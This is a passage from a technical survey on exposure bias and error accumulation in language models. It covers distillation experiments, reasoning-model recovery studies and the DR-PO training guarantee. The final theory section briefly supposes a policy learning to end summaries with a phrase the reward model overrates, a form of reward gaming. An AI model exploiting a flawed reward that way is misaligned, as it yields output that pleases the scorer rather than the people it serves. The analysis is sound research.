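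| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

Arora and colleagues also give a figure of over 70 percent for greedy search elsewhere in the paper. Among the four sampling methods, those with more excess error also produce more repetition, and the two deterministic methods do far worse on both measures. They take this as evidence that accumulated error lowers the quality of text, and suggest that randomness keeps the model from drifting into unfamiliar contexts.

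The accumulated error is much closer in size to the best case than to the worst, although they describe its growth as nearly quadratic. If the excess is 39 percent at 512 tokens and rose in a straight line from zero, the accumulated error is about 306·ε after 256 tokens and 714·ε after 512, where the worst case would have been 262,144·ε. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the error by 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

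Arora and colleagues also wanted to explain how GPT-2 could have a fairly good perplexity on Wikipedia text (37.5) and still write badly. Perplexity is computed from the teacher-forcing loss, so it uses only human-written prefixes. As they extended the texts, perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the average error after human-written prefixes, because the two are versions of the same quantity. Its correlation with the regret per token was only 0.40, so perplexity is a poor guide to what a model does with its own text.

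### Why the verdicts differ

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer-XL, 4 layers, trained on the source's text | GPT-2, 117 million parameters |
| Stand-in for the human writer | The model that wrote the training text | GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia |
| Length of prompt and prefix | 40 to 120 tokens | Up to 512 tokens |
| Measure of error | Total variation, Jensen–Shannon | KL divergence |
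| Loss on own text with plain sampling | 0 to 3% | 39% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the program picks tokens. With greedy search, which always takes the likeliest token, GPT-2 fell into loops, and in one sample it kept repeating that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Arora and colleagues count this as exposure bias, reasoning that the method of picking tokens doesn't affect ε, so the difference in quality can't come from the model or its training. That doesn't follow, because training may give too much probability to repetition, and greedy search would bring out this flaw more than sampling would. He and colleagues treat the fact that very likely text is often bad as a separate problem, the likelihood trap. Teacher forcing prepares a model for plain sampling, so greedy search adds a mismatch of its own.

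Even when both studies use plain sampling, Arora and colleagues find an excess of 39 percent, and He and colleagues find at most 3 percent. The 39 percent is an average over 512 tokens. If that average rises in a straight line from zero, the excess at any token is twice the average up to that token, which gives about 15 percent at token 100. He and colleagues measured 0 to 1 percent there and saw no rise between 20 and 100 tokens. So the longer texts seem to explain why Arora and colleagues' number is larger, but not why only they find that the excess grows.

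The measure of error probably matters more. KL divergence has no upper limit, whereas total variation can't exceed 1. Suppose the oracle gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.001. If the model's probability falls to 0.00001, the KL divergence rises by 2.3 and the total variation distance by less than 0.001. A few prefixes after which the model is confidently wrong can therefore dominate KL divergence but barely affect total variation. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. When someone samples text, a token with either probability is nearly always absent, and total variation reflects that.

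The stand-in for the human writer may also inflate the result. In the synthetic setting of He and colleagues, the source generated the data, so its probabilities are correct by definition after any prefix. The oracle in the other study was trained on human text, so GPT-2's looping or incoherent text is unfamiliar to it too, and part of the excess error could be the oracle's own exposure bias. GPT-2 also lacked the oracle's extra training on Wikipedia, so the measure mixes the effect of unfamiliar prefixes with the difference between Wikipedia and the rest of the web.

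Model size explains less, since both models were small. If anything, theory gives less reason to expect a small exposure bias in He and colleagues' setting, because a 4-layer student can't be expected to represent a 16-layer source exactly. Their result suggests that exposure bias is small for short continuations of Wikipedia text with plain sampling. Arora and colleagues' result shows that a model's errors on its own text can rise over several hundred tokens, but it is weaker evidence about how much readers would notice.

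### Translation

Both studies concern open-ended writing, where a mistake can still lead to a different but acceptable text. In translation, the source sentence constrains the output, so mistakes are clearer, but the sentence also remains in the model's input and can help it recover.

He et al. tried a small version of their experiment with a German-to-English translation system, forcing its first three tokens and letting it write the rest. Without forcing, the system correctly translated a German clause meaning "as soon as the judge saw me". When forced to start with "what else is", it continued "it that the judge saw me ?". When forced to start with three random words, it continued "as the judge saw me". The system recovered the topic both times, but the full translations were still bad. He et al. did not compute a ratio, and they caution that exposure bias could still be serious in translation,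 especially for longer texts.

A ratio like EB-M would be misleading for translation, because translation researchers usually score a system against one reference. In one example, the reference for a German sentence that means "we can't just do that" is "It is impossible for us to do that". A system that receives "It is" as its prefix can easily guess the rest, while a system that starts with "We can't" gets a low score for a good translation. The human-written prefix raises the score by giving away part of the answer, and the experimenter could mistake the gain for exposure bias. Open-ended writing avoids this problem because there are thousands of references.

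Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, linked exposure bias to hallucinations, fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. Hallucinations are most common under domain shift, when a system translates a different kind of text from the kind it learned on. Wang and Sennrich found that a training method that scores translations sampled from the system reduced hallucinations. This suggests that tests on familiar text could understate the harm from exposure bias. Arora and colleagues object that neither this paper nor Schmidt's directly connects the poor generalization to exposure bias. The training method also changed more than the prefixes, so the improvement has more than one possible cause.

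### Measurements on distilled models

Exposure bias is easier to measure in distillation than in training on human text, because the teacher can give next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one the student wrote. Two papers from 2026 use this property.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as a difference instead of a ratio. It is the student's average divergence from the teacher on the student's own prefixes, minus its average divergence on the teacher's prefixes. The student's error in use is therefore its training error plus the exposure bias. They compared training on soft labels, which are the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, with training on hard labels, which are single tokens sampled from those probabilities. Soft labels contain more information, but a mixture of the two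 gave better students than soft labels alone.

They traced the gain with a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, both from the Qwen family. Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes, but it reduced exposure bias by more, so the student was closer to the teacher on the student's own text. With invented numbers, a student trained without hard labels might have a training error of 0.30 and an exposure bias of 0.20, for a total of 0.50, while one trained with them might have 0.33 and 0.12, for a total of 0.45. In this comparison, exposure bias is large enough to decide which student is better, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it hardly matters.

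Their explanation is that some tokens matter far more than others. At a *bridge*, such as a plus sign in a derivation, the next token has to be exact, and an error ruins what follows. In a *garden*, several tokens will do, such as "great" in place of "excellent". To tell bridges from gardens, they consider a policy that follows the teacher everywhere except after one prefix, where it always produces one particular token. The token's sensitivity is how much this single change increases the student's divergence from the teacher, per visit to that prefix. The exposure bias is at most the sum of the student's deviations from the teacher, each weighted by the token's sensitivity, plus a term that grows with the square of the deviations. Hard labels push the student towards one token, which helps at bridges, and soft labels preserve variety in gardens.

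If this is right, it would also help to explain why He and colleagues found such small effects. Most word choices in Wikipedia prose are safe if nobody checks the facts, and one would expect larger effects in mathematics and code. The explanation is incomplete, though. As Wang and colleagues point out, hard and soft labels lead to the same student under KL divergence when data is unlimited and the student can represent the teacher. The benefit of hard labels must therefore depend on limited data or limited students, and the theory doesn't predict how large it will be.

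*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) plots exposure bias against the length of the generated text for distilled students. Its method trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final probabilities, and it gave clearly lower exposure bias than standard distillation. For a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters, adding the intermediate layers to the training also raised the average overlap with reference answers from 17.6 to 21.1 on a 100-point scale. Matching the layers could have improved the answers by itself, so these results only suggest that the lower bias contributed to the higher score.

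In both papers, the student trained on prefixes it had not written both before and after the improvement, but the training target changed. So a model's exposure bias depends on more than the source of its training prefixes, and a researcher can't conclude from a low value that the model trained on its own text.

None of these studies measured a frontier model. GPT-2 was small even in 2022, and the student models in the distillation experiments described here have at most a few billion parameters. The studies' results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, or for the long answers of current reasoning models.

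### When given prefixes are the lesser evil

Even where exposure bias exists, training a model on its own prefixes can do more harm than good. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, found this in a system that searches long documents instead of writing text. The system picks passages one at a time, and each search takes into account the passages already found, so those passages serve as the prefix. Each test question requires three facts hidden in up to 10 million tokens.

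One study compared two ways of training a system to search for passages in several steps. The later searches followed either the system's own earlier picks, some of them wrong, or the correct passages. With 400,000 candidate passages, the system trained on its own picks ranked a wrong passage at least as high as the right one in 12 percent of the examples, compared with 4 percent for the system trained on correct passages. As the number of candidates rose from 100 to 400,000, the failure rate on the first search rose from 0.4 to 10 percent for the system trained on its own picks, but stayed below 3 percent for the other.

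The first search doesn't depend on earlier picks, so a mismatch between prefixes can't explain a failure there, but noise in the training signal can. When the system picked a wrong passage, its next training target was still the passage that would have followed the right one. Because all the searches share the same parameters, these bad targets could also harm the first search. Ranzato and colleagues had found the same flaw in scheduled sampling. On-policy distillation avoids it because the teacher provides a new target for whatever the student has written.

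Hu and Ji's finished system trained only on correct prefixes and had to rely on its own picks in use, but it still found all the required facts for more than 95 percent of the questions at 10 million tokens. The effect of exposure bias was therefore small over the system's three steps. Errors have little room to compound in so few steps, so this result is weak evidence about long answers.

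## Do errors grow or get repaired in long answers by current models?

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often produce thousands of tokens, and a well-known argument implies that answers this long should almost always be wrong. If a model gets 1 percent of its tokens wrong, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004 percent chance. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, made this argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing one token at a time).

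### What the 37 percent depends on

The formula needs two assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state before using it themselves. Every step must have the same chance of error, whatever happened before it, and the model must never correct a mistake, so that a single one ruins the answer. If the accuracy per step is p, the model then succeeds with probability s up to a length of

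H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and about 6,930 at 99.99 percent. Even if both assumptions held, the argument would set no fixed limit on answer length, because cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible answer about ten times as long.

Repair has a similar effect. If a model fixes 99 of every 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent does as much damage as a rate of 0.01 percent without repair, and a 100-token answer is right 99 percent of the time. An outside check can also help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks every step of a solution and lets the model retry a rejected step. In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, at most 1 in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong, and the model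 gets up to 12 attempts per step. The chance of completing every step correctly is then above 95.6 percent. Their bound is still a product over steps, like LeCun's, and the model does better than the bound if later steps sometimes undo an accepted mistake.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object instead to the idea that all tokens carry the same risk. Most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and the nearby text. A few *key tokens*, such as those that state a fact or a logical connection, depend on distant context or on knowledge. With k key tokens in an answer of n tokens, and separate error rates for the two kinds,

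P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They cite a measurement in which about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. Suppose that the model gets 10 percent of key tokens wrong and 0.01 percent of the others, which averages out at roughly 1 percent. A 100-token answer with 9 key tokens is then correct 38 percent of the time, about the same as in LeCun's argument. The two models differ only for longer answers, and only if key tokens become rarer as the answer grows:

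| Growth in the number of key tokens | Key tokens in a 1,000-token answer | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90 | 0.007% |
| With the square root of length | 28 | 5% |
| With the logarithm of length | 14 | 21% |
| None | 9 | 35% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer's length and may stop growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. But if the measured 9 percent held at every length, k would grow in proportion to length, as in the first row, and reliability would fall almost as fast as under the simple argument. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The formula also leaves out repair, because it assumes that one wrong key token ruins the answer.

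### Long answers in practice

Current models write correct answers so long that they would be practically impossible if 1 percent of tokens contained a fatal error. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores and answer lengths for several small reasoning models on seven sets of mostly mathematical problems. JustRL-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 9,308 tokens per answer and scored 44 percent on average. At a 1 percent error rate, its chance of writing an answer of that length without a fatal error would be about 10⁻⁴¹. Even if every failure came from a single slip rather than the difficulty of the problem, the rate of fatal slips would be only about 1 in 11,000 tokens. The scores don't show whether the model rarely slips or often slips and recovers.

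Sinha and colleagues tested long answers on a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words, then a list of words whose numbers it has to add up. GPT-5 gave the right total at least 80 percent of the time for lists of up to 2,176 words, which corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were the leading models of 2025, and they differed by a factor of 18 in how far they could go, although the problem needs no insight. (The numbers can be added in any order, so the test is not strictly sequential.)

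Another version of the task shows that errors can lead to more errors. The model received one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of its earlier totals with wrong ones, then checked whether at turn 100 it correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more often the model got this addition wrong. Larger models did better with a long history, but even models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, did worse after wrong totals. Assuming that errors are independent is therefore too optimistic for these models.

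Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or the models may work out each turn afresh because the history omits their earlier reasoning. If the second explanation is right, the models avoid the influence of their old mistakes without repairing them. The wrong totals were in finished replies, so the experiment did not test mistakes in the middle of a chain of reasoning, which stay in the prefix while the model continues.

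### How much the opening decides

In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The problems came from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem, they collected four correct and four incorrect answers from a model, kept the first 15 percent of each, and had the same model continue each opening eight times.

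When models continued from the opening of an incorrect answer, accuracy fell by up to 27.5 percent, with the largest drop for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME. When they continued from the opening of a correct answer, it rose by up to 20.2 percent. Adding "wait" or "however" to a bad opening, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 percent. The effect was already visible when the first 15 percent of the answer was supplied, and it levelled off at about 35 percent. Sun and colleagues call this the *beginning lock-in effect*.

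The true difference between good and bad openings is probably larger than the measured one. Suppose half of a model's openings to a problem lead to success with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. Then 30 percent of correct answers start from poor openings, and 30 percent of incorrect answers start from good ones. Continuations would succeed 58 percent of the time from the openings of correct answers and 42 percent of the time from the openings of incorrect answers. Sorting openings by whether the original answer was correct would therefore show a gap of 16 points, although the true gap is 40.

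Lock-in is not exposure bias, though. The model wrote all these openings itself, and its accuracy from the prompt alone is the average of its accuracy after every opening it might write, so gains after good openings balance losses after bad ones. The study shows that models often fail to repair a poor start, but continuing their own text may not lower their accuracy on average.

In some failed answers, the damage occurs at a single point. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed answers by Qwen3-4B to AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples shown, continuations from the early cuts often succeeded, but then the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. This pattern fits a few key decisions better than a steady accumulation of small errors. But the examples are a selection, and all come from answers that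 ended up wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often a model gets past such a point.

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that early errors did less damage than late ones. The study took correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to grade-school word problems, changed one number and had the model continue. In four-step solutions, an error in the second step lowered accuracy by 15 points, one in the third by 30 and one in the last by 52. (The paper's appendix instead gives drops of about 60 points at all three positions, so the size of the trend is uncertain.) This result is compatible with lock-in, even though it seems to point the other way. The model can still check an altered number against the problem and the earlier steps, and it has more room to do so when the error comes early. A poor opening, however, may commit the model to an approach that doesn't work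 without containing any false statement.

### When one model continues another's text

The lock-in study had each model continue its own openings, whereas Zu and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B continue each other's on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Alone, the smaller model solved 73.8 percent and the larger one 85.8 percent. The models then swapped openings of equal length. As the openings got longer, the smaller model's accuracy rose and the larger model's fell.

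The larger model's score was almost certain to fall when it continued the smaller model's openings, and the smaller model's score was almost certain to rise in the reverse case. If the opening were the whole answer, the larger model would score 73.8 percent and the smaller one 85.8. How soon the scores change is more informative. Zu and colleagues found that the larger model's score fell further as the opening got longer, so it didn't fully make up for the smaller model's text. A model that could repair anything would have stayed near 85.8 percent until very little of the answer was left to write. The study drew one answer per problem, which leaves a standard error of nearly 2 points on each score, so small changes after short openings are hard to tell from chance.

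Zu and colleagues conclude that, in on-policy distillation, the teacher's judgements of the student's text are most reliable near the beginning, and they train only on the first 20 percent of each answer.

In bad cases, a model gets stuck repeating itself. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. During training, the share of the student's answers containing a repetitive loop rose from 17 to 48 percent. In one math answer, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

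They then tested whether the teacher would break out of such a loop. They selected answers in which at least 30 percent of the tokens were repetitive, cut each one 200 tokens after the loop began, and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. They counted the loop as continuing if at least 80 percent of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text also occurred in the last 256 tokens of the student's. By this measure, the teacher continued the loop in 93 percent of cases.

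He and colleagues' much smaller model had recovered from random words, but random words contain no pattern to continue. Repetition does, and each repeat makes the next one easier to predict. After sixteen repetitions, the divergence between student and teacher was 63 times smaller. A student can therefore look well trained by distillation's measure while its answer is useless. Zu and colleagues also found that their two models disagreed most near the start of an answer and less later on. This doesn't show that answers become safer as they get longer, because a teacher that continues bad text instead of correcting it would produce the same decline.

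The 93 percent figure is probably close to a worst case, because the prefixes were selected for being loops and the teacher always chose its most likely token, a method that also drove GPT-2 into loops. Yu and colleagues didn't report how often the teacher would escape if it sampled its tokens, as models usually do in practice.

### Mistakes, unfamiliar text and hints

When a model continues another writer's text, its score can change because the text contains mistakes, is unlike anything the model would write, or gives away part of the solution. Only the effect of unfamiliarity is exposure bias. The cross-prefix test mixes all three effects, because the smaller model's text contains more mistakes and is also unfamiliar to the larger model, while the larger model's text contains fewer mistakes and more of the solution. Zu and colleagues attribute the larger model's drop in score to unfamiliarity.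 But the smaller model improved even though it was also continuing unfamiliar text, so mistakes and hints must have mattered more in its case.

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted a model while it reasoned about a problem it could solve, and inserted a passage that the same model had written about a different problem. The style was therefore familiar but the content was wrong. They tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9 percent of the time on average. Stronger models did not recover more reliably. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest score on the ordinary benchmarks, 82.6 percent, but recovered in only 33.4 percent of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9 percent on the benchmarks and recovered in 98.4 percent of cases.

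The inserted passage did the most harm when it came at the start, before the model had written anything about the problem. When Li and Goyal left the first paragraph of the original reasoning in place, where models usually restate the question, recovery rose above 83.5 percent for all but two models. So part of the harm at the start probably comes from the model losing track of which problem it is solving.

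The ability to recover also depends on training. Small models that Li and Goyal trained on correct answers from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those trained on answers from two other models, although their benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest this is because reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts, whereas a teacher's correct answers contain few examples of recovering from errors.

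Much of what a weaker model gains from a stronger one's text can come from hints rather than copying. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning by stronger models into ten parts and gave weaker models a growing share of it. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, they could do little more than copy. In 94.5 percent of their successes on AIME problems, the first correct answer came only after the solution had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, 88 percent of the successes came before the solution appeared.

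Cheng and colleagues examined 494 cases in which the weaker model had failed without help and the text did not yet contain the answer. A language model sorted the cases by what the text had supplied, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked. About half of the texts had supplied an approach, and the other half had supplied intermediate results. Such text helps because it contains part of the solution, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the model would do equally well after an opening it wrote itself.

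Openings written by stronger models help less on harder problems. Li and Goyal gave ten models such openings for problems that each model could solve at most once in eight attempts. No model succeeded more than 9.2 percent of the time on the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten. On each model's own list of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7 percent, but 18.6 percent of the openings already contained the answer.

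In the same experiment, familiarity with an opening's style didn't seem to help. Qwen3-1.7B had learned from the answers of a much larger Qwen3 model, so that model's style should be familiar to it, yet it did no better with openings by that model than with openings by others. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, partial solutions to advanced problems restated with new variable names. Some of the partial solutions came from experts and some from the model's own earlier attempt. The expert versions helped more, although they were less familiar. Neither kind included the final answer, and a difference in length did not explain the gap. But an expert's partial solution is likely to be the better hint, so this comparison can't show that unfamiliarity does no harm, only that better content can outweigh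 any harm.

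## What does a guarantee for training from dataset prefixes promise?

A model often does better when it continues a good opening by another writer, and some training methods use this. In dataset reset policy optimization (DR-PO), a policy is trained by finishing stored answers, but in use it gets only the prompt. Chang and colleagues, who developed the method, proved a theorem that limits how far the trained policy can fall short of a *comparator policy* when the trained policy writes the whole answer itself. The comparator can be any policy whose answers turn up often enough in the stored data, and it doesn't have to be the best possible policy.

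### Training step by step

In the version the theorem covers, the reference model writes all the stored text. It produces M pairs of answers, which people compare, and a separate set of answers that nobody has to judge. Training then runs as follows.

1. Fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons. The theory supposes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability Φ(r*(A) − r*(B)), where r* is a true score that nobody observes and Φ is a rising curve, usually 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training picks the scoring rule under which people's actual choices are most probable.
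2. Take a stored answer and cut it just before a random position h, with every position from 1 to H equally likely.
3. Let the current policy finish the answer. (In the theory, the reference model picks the first new token half of the time.)
4. Score the finished answer with the reward model.
5. After N such rollouts, fit a *critic*, which predicts the final score from a prefix and a candidate for the next token.
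6. Move the policy towards tokens for which the critic predicts high scores, and charge it for moving away from the reference model.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one round, and training runs for T rounds. The update in step 6 has an exact formula,

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^c · π_old(a | s)^(1−c) · exp[(1 − c)·η·Q(s, a)], with c = ηβ/(1 + ηβ).

Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction for token a after prefix s, η is the step size, and β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose that after "What to bring with" both the policy and the reference model give "me" and "for" a probability of 0.5 each, and that the critic predicts a score of 0.8 after "me" and 0.6 after "for". With η = β = 1, the first update raises the probability of "me" to 0.525. If the predictions stay the same, further updates raise it toward a limit of 0.55. With β = 0.1, the limit would be 0.88.

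When the policy picks an odd word during a rollout, it has to continue from that word, and the final score depends on how well it does so. DR-PO therefore removes the mismatch in the continuation, but the prefix still comes from the dataset.

The random cut gives the policy the least practice on the early tokens, which the rest of the answer will follow. The policy writes the last token in every rollout, but it writes token 10 only if the cut comes at position 10 or earlier, which happens in 10 of 53 cases, or 19 percent. It writes the first token in only 2 percent of rollouts.

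### From the comparator's prefixes to the prompt alone

The theorem has to relate training from dataset prefixes to performance when the model generates from the prompt. It does this with the *performance difference lemma*. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the lemma for reinforcement learning in general, and the proof for text takes only a few lines.

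Let V(s) be the average score that the learner's policy π gets when it finishes an answer from prefix s. What matters in use is V(x), its average from the prompt x alone. Now let the comparator π_c write a whole answer y₁ … y_H, and ask at each point along it what the learner would score on average if it took over there. At the start this is V(x). At the end there is nothing left to write, so it is simply the answer's score, r(y). The changes along the way have to add up to the difference:

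r(y) − V(x) = Σₕ [ V(y₁ … yₕ) − V(y₁ … yₕ₋₁) ].

Each bracket is the gain from letting the comparator choose one more token before the learner takes over. Reinforcement learning calls this the *advantage* of the token, A(s, a). It is positive if token a is better than the learner's own average choice after prefix s, given that the learner writes everything afterwards. Averaging over the comparator's answers gives the lemma, with J for a policy's average score from the prompt:

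J(π_c) − J(π) = Σₕ E over prefixes s and next tokens a written by π_c [ A(s, a) ].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner averages a score of 0.50 when it writes a summary from the post alone, 0.55 when it continues from the first ten tokens of a comparator's summary, and 0.68 when it continues from the first 20. The comparator's finished summary scores 0.80. The learner's shortfall of 0.30 is the sum of 0.05 from the first ten tokens, 0.13 from the next ten and 0.12 from the rest.

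All the prefixes in the sum come from the comparator. The learner's own text affects the sum only through V, which is an average over the learner's continuations. If the learner tends to turn one mistake into several, V is lower and the advantages of the comparator's tokens are larger. DR-PO can account for these later mistakes because it lets the policy finish the answer itself. Behaviour cloning would miss them because it scores only the next token after a stored prefix.

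Swapping the two policies gives an equally valid formula that uses the learner's own prefixes. The advantages in this formula depend on how well the comparator could complete those prefixes. Estimating these advantages would require having the comparator available during training to complete text it would not have written.

### Why good starting points help

By the lemma, the learner does at least as well as the comparator if no token has a positive advantage at any prefix the comparator visits, so training can concentrate on those prefixes. Reinforcement learning that always starts from the prompt concentrates on the learner's prefixes instead. Kakade and Langford call this difference a *measure mismatch*. A small change to the policy at a prefix affects its score in proportion to how often the policy visits that prefix, but the shortfall depends on how often the comparator visits it.

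Their example is a row of 50 positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions lead left and one leads right, so an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and gets no signal to learn from until then. In a second example, with two situations, ordinary training reduced the more valuable one's share of visits from 20 percent to as little as one in ten million, and learning nearly stopped.

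The remedy is to choose where attempts begin. Kakade and Langford suggest starting from states that a good policy tends to visit, if those are known. When training a model on a hard proof, they often are, because a finished proof passes through them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, when learning from an expert's demonstrations, such starts can reduce the number of attempts from exponential in the horizon to polynomial.

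Training's starting points rarely match the comparator's prefixes exactly, and the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. Kakade and Langford's bound applies when no policy could gain more than a small amount ε on average at the prefixes training visits. The shortfall from the comparator is then at most ε times a factor for the horizon, times the largest ratio between how often the comparator visits a prefix and how often training does. An opening that makes up 1 in 10 of the comparator's answers but only 1 in 1,000 of the training prefixes has a ratio of 100. Training could neglect this opening almost entirely without raising its average error much, even though the comparator's score may depend on it.

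Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call such a ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient, and work on learning from stored data uses the term *concentrability coefficient*. If the data never contain an opening that the comparator uses, the coefficient is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that, in this case, no algorithm that learns only from stored data can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the data.

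### The theorem and its coefficients

Let J* be the average true score of answers that a policy writes from the prompt alone. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ and says, up to constant factors in the two error terms,

J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ (√C_TR + √C_SFT)·ε_reward + 2H·√C_ST·ε_value + 2H^1.5·r_max·log C_ST / √T + β·H·log C_ST.

Here r_max is the highest possible score. The policy π̂ picks one of the T policies from training at random and uses it to generate the whole answer. Each coefficient is a ratio of probabilities, with the reference model's probability in the denominator.

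| Coefficient | What the ratio compares with the reference model | Error it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| C_TR | How likely the comparator is to write a given whole answer | The reward model's error on the comparator's answers |
| C_ST | How likely the comparator is to write a given prefix and next token | The critic's error |
| C_SFT | How likely the learner is to write a given whole answer | The reward model's error on the learner's answers |

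Each coefficient is the largest such ratio over all answers or prefixes. For C_SFT, the maximum is also over every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference model at every prefix, because nobody knows in advance which policies training will produce.

To see where the terms come from, write Ĵ for the average score according to the reward model instead of the true one. The proof splits the shortfall into three parts:

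J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) = [J*(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂)].

The first bracket is positive if the reward model scores the comparator too low, and the third is positive if it scores the learner too high. The middle bracket is the learner's shortfall relative to the comparator under the reward model, and the performance difference lemma rewrites it as a sum over the comparator's prefixes. Users see only the answers that the learner writes from the prompt alone, and these answers are a source of error only in the third bracket.

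In DR-PO's guarantee, the danger of self-generated prefixes is that the reward model must score unfamiliar text. Suppose the policy learns that the reward model gives high scores to summaries ending in "any advice would be great". If the reference model writes this ending once in 1,000 summaries and the learner writes it half the time, the ratio is 500. The reward model was trained on few human judgments of such summaries, so it may be badly wrong about the text the learner now often writes. When a program can check the answer, as in many mathematics problems, both reward-model terms vanish. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound for that case without these terms, but it assumes that the prefixes come from correct answers that some policy in the class reproduces exactly.

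### The three kinds of error

The reward model's average error on the reference model's answers is

ε_reward ≈ κ·√( log(|R|/δ) / M ),

where |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules and M the number of comparisons. The factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the curve Φ, and it measures how little a comparison can reveal. If the better answer wins nearly every time, people's choices show which answer is better but hardly how much better. For the logistic curve, κ is about 5 if scores range from 0 to 1, and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5.

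The square roots of the coefficients come from using the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers to bound its error on the comparator's answers. The mean squared error is small on the reference model's answers, but if the comparator writes some of those answers up to C times as often, it can be up to C times as large on the comparator's answers, because all the error might be in the answers that the comparator writes more often. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it can grow by a factor of up to √C.

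Similarly, the critic's error is roughly r_max·√(log(T|F|/δ)/N), where |F| is the number of candidate critics and N is the number of rollouts per round. The factor H appears because the lemma sums errors over H positions. The factor 2 appears because an advantage compares predictions for the comparator's token and the learner's token, and both can be wrong.

The last two terms would remain even with a perfect reward model and a perfect critic. The first depends on how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach the comparator, and it shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second, β·H·log C_ST, comes from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which holds the policy back from the comparator's behaviour throughout training. A smaller β reduces this term but lets the policy move further from the text on which the reward model is reliable, which increases C_SFT.

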